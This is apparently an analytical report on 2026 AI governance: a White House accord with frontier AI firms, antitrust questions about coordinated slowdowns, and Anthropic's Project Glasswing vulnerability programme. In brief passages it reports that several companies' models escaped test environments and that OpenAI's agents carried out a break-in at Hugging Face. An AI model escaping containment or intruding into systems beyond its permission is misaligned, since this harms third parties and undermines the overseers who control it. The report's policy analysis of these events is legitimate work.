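### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The signatories of the newest pledge are fewer and closer to the frontier. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a short document at the White House. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the text Trump posted is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whereas Duball and the Cato Institute's Londono call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly two names for one document, since the date, the companies and the four measures all match. Despite the title Trump used, the document covers AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026),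 in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for the technology.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which had stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum and is now part of SpaceX. Two of the Forum's six members, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text.

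Zuckerberg was the pledge's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before, and Stan reports that it came out of a conversation there between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. Both men had opposed the government's earlier plan for a jointly run body. Their role helps explain why so many rivals could sign and why the pledge creates no outside body with power over any of them.

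*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The accord set no dates for them. The administration and the companies agreed on dates two months later, and the White House published them on 3 December. The table combines the four layers with the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

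| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
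| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from both sets of checkers and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of a test environment. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which overlaps with the work planned for the Standards Authority.

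Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would normally sue a company for deceiving the public about its safety practices.

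The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now follows the companies' progress. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord contains no penalty to back up this warning, but the administration can put pressure on companies in other ways and has already delayed several models.

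Duball describes the accord as a stopgap pending a federal law. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", but they set no end date and named no successor. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Johnson told reporters that technological advances had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Because a replacement has no sponsor or date, the accord could last a long time.

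### What the deadlines will and won't show

The 2026 commitments are easier to check than those of 2023. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, but the 2023 commitments gave no way to tell when a company had done enough to "empower" its safety team. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The December dates at least partly meet the recommendation to be precise.

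Verification is still the weak point. The auditors have no deadline, and the companies have not promised to publish the auditors' findings. Each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Those standards are also internal, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets a standard that is too low. The companies also say only that they "aim" to hold the board meeting.

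Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for any claim that someone controls a frontier model. The claim should include a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that others can measure, and a method of stopping the model that has been used or tested under independent observation. The Joint Commitment now has dates, but it has no measurable results and no tested power to stop anything. Six executives signed it, though signing a pledge is different from answering for the release of a particular model. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outside evaluators at most labs can ask, warn or publish, but they cannot stop a model.

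They suggest "how many decisions changed after a challenge" as the most informative number. A company could publish it without revealing anything useful to competitors, and it would show whether the four layers restrain anyone, which a list of newly hired auditors cannot do. Londono sees the commitment as mostly a positive step toward self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One is surely what happens when an auditor reports that the controls do not work and the board releases the model anyway.

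### Which promises have held

Developers have mostly kept promises that suited their business. They publish what their models can do, and those whose models generate images mostly label the images as AI-generated. These promises needed little enforcement, so keeping them is weak evidence that companies will accept restraint.

Companies have also kept some promises that were demanding but specific. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would admit embedded evaluators, and by November they had started work. The promise was easy to check, rivals and critics were watching, and keeping it did not require delaying a model. For the same reasons, auditors may well be hired by the end of December.

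Official attention helps companies keep voluntary commitments, but it can lapse. In 2023 the Biden administration promised to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". No one formally withdrew the pledges when the administration left office, but no one in government had set up a way to monitor them. The six companies agreed on dates for the Joint Commitment only after meeting the president's task force, and a later president could lose interest just as easily.

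Companies have been least reliable about keeping promises that would let a rival get ahead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all attached conditions to such promises, and Anthropic has withdrawn its most demanding promise. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 in response to a visible failure, a break-in by its own agents. The general pledges of 2023 had not led to such a pause.

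Lawsuits may become a steadier source of pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers argue the agents' autonomy is no defense. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts act only after harm has occurred, but a lawsuit does not depend on a company's goodwill or on which party holds the White House, and a company cannot escape it by revising its own safety policy.

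## Competition law and the request for an exemption

Developers can be sued for breaking their safety promises, but they can also be sued and penalized under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, for making a promise together. Competition law is based on the assumption that customers do best when companies compete on price, quality and speed, and a safety agreement may require AI developers to compete less. Some developers have asked the US government for legal protection, and the terms of any exemption would affect how long private coordination lasts.

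### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own does not break section 1.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause has exactly the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

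A pause might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more charitable toward a pause in frontier AI development, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

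The case he cites against output limits, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, also helps developers a little. The Court applied the rule of reason because college football teams must agree on some things to have a game to sell. But AI developers have sold competing models for years without a joint release rule, so they would struggle to show that their product depends on one.

Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss (treble damages), and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole sum. In a hypothetical case where a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $5 a month in lost quality for a year, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to deter developers' lawyers, whether or not the companies would eventually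 win.

The EU equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition by their object or their effect. A restriction "by object" resembles a per se violation because the authority need not prove that the agreement did any harm. But companies can still try to justify the agreement by showing that it brings benefits, shares them fairly with consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

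They have to make that judgment largely by themselves. As Constantin points out, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbor since then for standards among competitors covers sustainability. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind national courts. Even with an exemption from Congress, a slowdown that affected models sold in Europe could therefore be challenged there.

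### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

| Agreement | Example | Main legal danger | Likely treatment in US courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat reports | A developer tells its rivals about a new jailbreak | The conversation moves on to prices or product plans | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Common tests | Developers use one test for help with biological weapons | The companies that write the test design it to exclude a rival | Rule of reason |
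| Common release conditions | No member releases a model until an auditor has passed it | The companies jointly control when products reach customers | Uncertain, and dependent on the design |
| Joint slowdown | No member trains a model beyond a shared limit | The companies directly limit output and quality | Serious risk of per se illegality |

Even the safest forms of coordination make lawyers nervous. Chinese labs have been accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, Anthropic caught labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. American developers could spot such campaigns sooner by comparing suspicious accounts. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI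 Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole's testimony that members of the Frontier Model Forum "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", though they had cautiously discussed how to identify it. The difference probably matters because a joint response could involve rivals agreeing to refuse the same customers, which looks like a boycott.

The legal risk of a common test depends on what happens when a model fails. If the testers only publish the result, the developer can still release the model and customers can decide for themselves whether to use it. But if the other developers agree to cut off anyone who uses the model, they are using the test to remove a competitor. The planned Standards Authority would face this legal risk if it gave its certificates commercial force.

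Common release conditions can delay new models even when they seem harmless because they help the government. Just Security describes a case where several developers want to give federal testers more than the 30 days of early access that an executive order requests. Each fears falling behind its competitors if it waits alone. They could all agree on 90 days, but that would also delay every model by the same period.

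Felstead finds a coordinated pause more defensible if each developer signs its own contract with a single auditor than if rivals make a pact directly. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the arrangement as an ordinary restraint of trade made through an auditor.

A joint slowdown carries the most legal risk, and the features that make it effective increase that risk. In the repeated game described earlier, a pact lasts only if the companies can detect and punish cheating. Felstead notes that commitments, verification and consequences for defection also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge in court, but it would do less to stop a race. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would run into this problem if rivals formally adopted it. Embedded evaluators mostly avoid it,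 because each developer can admit them without anyone else's consent.

### From the waiver request to *Buist v. Anthropic*

Anthropic at first asked only for "clarity on antitrust regulation" (quoted in Lawfare), so that labs would know whether they could work together on safety standards.

By the summer of 2026, Amodei was already defending his motives. In August, Fortune (2026) reported David Sacks's complaint that Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, like the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Amodei answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to make proposals that would "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". An antitrust waiver would fit that description only if the companies used it to slow themselves down rather than their smaller rivals.

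In his September essay, Amodei requested a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. In Constantin's account, governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. But Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of AI progress, and permission to discuss such limits would not by itself make it legal to agree on them.

Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

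On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action, in the federal court for Northern California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

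They rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei showed he knew the conduct was legally risky by requesting a waiver, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without it. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

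Stan wrote two days after the filing, when the case consisted only of the complaint. To get much further, the plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible, since similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The public evidence of an agreement is mixed. When Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, neither named a model that his company would delay. Lehane's confirmation of joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can meet for weeks about standards without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

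Whatever the outcome, the case shows that even a friendly federal administration cannot promise that private citizens will not sue. Altman's decision not to wait led to the lawsuit within four days.

Federal officials were also skeptical. The companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term implies that the exemption would protect the companies from competitors. In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

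Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests can be consistent. Passing a safety law might take years, and companies could need permission to coordinate until then. That explanation supports only a temporary exemption, and fits a narrow waiver better than the broad one Law360 describes.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress already had a proposal when Amodei published his essay. On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day.

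The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks. In principle this covers all four kinds of agreement, including a joint slowdown. But the sponsors' one-page summary lists only sharing threat information and assistance as things companies can do. It mentions "coordinated action" once, as something that requires advance notice.

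The bill covers these risks:

- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these dangers;
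- unauthorized access that could lead to them or that benefits one of the four countries.

A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct served another purpose. Companies that receive information from rivals would need internal controls on how they use it. These are real safeguards, but the exemption is a defense that companies raise after someone sues. The bill would therefore improve a developer's chances of winning a lawsuit but not prevent one, and the developer might still spend years proving its good faith.

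Under the bill, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction before starting a coordinated delay. They could then start immediately, without approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their good faith, or if the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The department would have to withhold every notice from the public.

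The bill's protection for sharing information expressly does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization or boycotts. That sentence does not mention coordinated delays. The purpose test would probably exclude a delay meant to raise prices, but extending the list would be simpler. A more important weakness is that the test depends on companies' motives. It would protect an agreement made in good faith even if the agreement entrenched its members, which Karpf's argument about Anthropic implies could happen.

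An earlier version gave public agencies more power. In June, Latta proposed adding the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defense bill. It protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the July bill protects the agreement itself. The amendment also required notice to both the attorney general and the FTC, and either could have ended the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill leaves out the FTC and drops that power, so an agency that opposed a pact would have to meet the bill's conditions in court.

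Neither version has a sunset clause. The sponsors modeled their bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about hacking but expires unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk reported that the 2015 law was due to lapse on 30 January 2026 after a temporary extension. Roll Call reported that a draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035, and that political objections had helped hold up a long-term renewal.

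Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The separate House bill has five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, but AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since the bill was introduced.

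### Is there enough room in existing law?

Many competition lawyers think developers can do a lot without an exemption. Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing options, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight, leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as Singh recommended for Project Glasswing, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. They can also register a formal joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits private plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. These tools suit a standards body with written rules better than two engineers who need to discuss a new attack the same day.

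The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected experts' answers on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Of the seven answers it quotes, only one leaves room for a formal exemption. Several experts wanted guidance from the agencies, including prompt business review letters. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that if safety could excuse one restraint, companies would soon ask courts to accept other social goals as excuses. The Chamber chose the contributors and does not name them beside their answers, so this is a sample of expert opinion, not a survey of the profession.

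People who had developed their own legislative proposal and advised the bill's sponsors take the opposite view in Just Security. They argue that legal uncertainty causes most of the harm. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had given companies some reassurance since 2000. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement. Official opinions on particular plans often take months, and small developers can least afford the legal advice they need in the meantime.

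They also explain why guidance might not be enough. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement could not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, and Congress passed the cybersecurity law twenty months later. According to Just Security, the law may not have changed the legal boundaries much, but it made them far clearer.

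This is a good argument for protecting threat reports, where most of the conduct is probably legal already and delay helps attackers. It is weaker for a joint slowdown, which could well be illegal now. Exempting a slowdown would give companies a new power over the market as well as legal clarity. Antitrust law also doesn't explain all of the developers' caution. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep them from cooperating. Three of the developers spent weeks planning a standards body without waiting for Congress.

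Hanley and Rao would deny the companies their exemption and instead structure the safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Talks held under existing law could produce shared threat reports and perhaps a common test, and developers could apply what they learned at their own companies. But the talks could not end in a binding promise to slow down without legal risk. People who think slowing down is urgent will see this as the plan's main defect, while Hanley and Rao presumably see it as an advantage because they consider the exemption request a ruse.

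A law requiring the slowdown would remove most of the problem because, as Felstead points out, companies obeying a legal mandate are not conspiring. In June, however, he saw no sign that such a law was imminent. If Congress passed the legislation that Amodei outlined in November, developers would have much less need for permission to set limits among themselves.

### How the terms could make an exemption temporary or permanent

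An exemption limited to threat reports would leave decisions about release dates with each company or with the government. One that covers slowdowns would let a group of companies make those decisions for everyone who buys their models. The Banks and Schiff bill covers a narrow set of risks but allows companies a broad range of responses to them.

Public records would help Congress decide when the arrangement had served its purpose. Under the bill, voters and rival developers might never learn which restrictions were in force, how long they had lasted or whether they had reduced any danger. Some details, such as how to carry out an attack, would have to stay secret, but the department could still publish the companies' names, the length of the delay and the general type of risk.

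If the exemption has an end date, the companies have to persuade Congress to renew it. Otherwise, opponents need a majority in Congress to repeal it, and its beneficiaries can spend their time defending it. A two-year limit would not be especially short, given how fast the time horizons METR measures for AI models are growing.

But an end date can also weaken the pact that the exemption is meant to allow. A company cooperates in the repeated game because it expects to benefit from cooperation later. If the exemption will certainly end after the next round, cheating in that round costs nothing afterward. Every company can foresee this, so the pact may collapse earlier too. Suppose instead that the exemption comes up for renewal after every round and has a probability *r* of surviving. The earlier condition for keeping the pact, δ ≥ 1/2, becomes:

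*r*δ ≥ 1/2

A company that gives the next round a weight of 0.8 would then cooperate only if it thought renewal was at least 62.5% likely. Less frequent renewals would lower that figure, because each one would protect several rounds of cooperation. This favors a term of a few years rather than a few months. It also favors publishing the criteria for renewal, so that companies that keep their promises can expect the exemption to be renewed. Congress could also end the exemption early if a pacing law took effect, provided the law punished companies for breaking the limits it took over.

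## Project Glasswing: from temporary consortium to company programme

A developer can restrict its own model without its rivals' agreement, so doing this carries less legal risk than joining a pact. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a model that was unusually good at hacking so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organizations took part at first. Six months later, Anthropic made the project part of a standing program for its customers. Glasswing is therefore a useful test of whether a private emergency measure ends once the emergency is over.

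### Members and terms

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

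Anthropic chose the members. Its eleven named partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Singh complained in ProMarket that outsiders could not tell how Anthropic had decided which organizations to include.

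Members could use Mythos to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In return, members would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

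The confidentiality terms that Tews described lasted about five weeks. In mid-May, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. The terms were part of the agreements that partners signed, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic as denying that there was ever a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement.

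Anthropic itself decides when to publish the flaws it finds in other people's open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Under its earlier policy, maintainers had 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic published it. For flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this period to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

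### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published its first results in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself. Anthropic reported that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity.

By then, people mostly at six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About 9% were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate assumes the unchecked 72% resemble the checked ones, which may not be true if reviewers started with the clearest cases.

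The partners reported much larger numbers from their own software, with more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found by May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In October, Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. This total is from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix their own products.

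Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 22 May and 2 November. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
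| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but about seven in eight still had no known fix. In May, Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Finding flaws faster does little for security until someone fixes them, and in the meantime an attacker with a similar model could find them too.

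Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since April and thinks the results fall far short of the launch claims. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. He also reports 217 fixes, but this counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and the dashboard for the same day shows 629.

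His criticism of the accuracy figures is stronger. By November, Anthropic reported that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms had reviewed were real. That figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Maintainers can also judge findings more harshly than the firms do. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports, found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed only six, all of low severity. This is one project, and the 94.2% may not apply to its reports, because VulnCheck links them to a newer scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers.

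In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's "trust us" was a big problem. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses his objections. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered them. But the hash does not show that a flaw is serious, and the ledger covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings. Anthropic also did not update the ledger from 22 May until early September, according to Garrity (2026).

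Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic partly agreed in its May update, writing that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws but missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse than Mythos at exploiting what they found. If that is right, Anthropic had a good reason to keep the model from the public, since attackers need to exploit flaws. It is less clear how much of an advantage the members had, because they mainly wanted to find flaws and other models could already do much of that. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the advantage was considerable in at least one case.

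Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high or critical flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Glasswing may have caused much of the rise, including through partners who did not credit Anthropic, but other companies were also using generally available models to find flaws. When Anthropic introduced a follow-up program for critical infrastructure and open-source software on 8 October, it acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

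### From a closed list to open applications

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice of members more clearly than the April announcement did. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic consulted the US government, existing partners and others before expanding. It did not name the new members, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Public bodies responsible for defending whole countries therefore needed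 a company's permission to use the model.

Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released a model of the same class to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reported that the company launched two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 was for approved users. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described Fable 5 as the most powerful model Anthropic had ever made for wider use.

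The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, and a company has good reason not to announce unfinished work. But Anthropic both set the condition for ending the restriction and decided when it had met that condition, a weakness the companies' safety frameworks share.

Anthropic then suspended both models to comply with US export controls, and on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The next day, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted. Anthropic had treated access for a short list of users as a step toward general release, but for a few days the government permitted only the limited access.

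According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic widened access again in August by making Mythos 5's hacking capabilities available through security companies' products. It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for work on open-source software and critical infrastructure.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given approved security teams versions of less capable models with fewer safeguards. The new program has three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access.

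Many more people can now apply. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher with a paid account and a government identity document can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The middle tier is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks to test defenses, and allows up to 75 users. The highest tier, Specialized Access, allows up to 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids and aircraft software. Anthropic reviews each application for that tier with the US government and sets no target time for the review.

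Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain data about their use so that it can monitor for misuse. If it sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw their access "in [its] sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's access scheme

OpenAI took a different route at first. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April but restricted what the model would do for unverified users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, describes three levels of access and compares how each handles a request for code that exploits a known flaw, which the user wants in order to check that a repair works. The ordinary model refuses or offers safer help. With Trusted Access for Cyber, the model writes the code but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI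 gave to a small group of defenders of critical infrastructure, will do both.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the public model. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's members had a model that nobody else could use. By October the two companies' schemes looked much alike:

| User | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
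|---|---|---|
| General public | Safeguards block most security work | Standard safeguards |
| Verified defender | Defense Access, open to individuals and organizations | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Authorized attacker testing defenses | Red Team Access, for organizations only | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview |
| Tester of critical systems | Specialized Access, with joint US government review | No separate level |

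The two companies could have arrived at similar policies without an agreement, because both faced the same problem. Code that proves a flaw is real can also be used in an attack, so each company chose to check who was asking. Defenders benefit from having two suppliers. Cisco, for example, was a launch partner in Glasswing and also worked with OpenAI, and a security team that one company turns away can apply to the other. But each company checks applicants under its own rules, so an attacker with a convincing false identity also gets two chances. A shared list of rejected applicants would reduce that risk, but it could shut an honest researcher out of both models and would increase the legal risk that the companies are accused of a joint boycott.

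### What ended and what became routine

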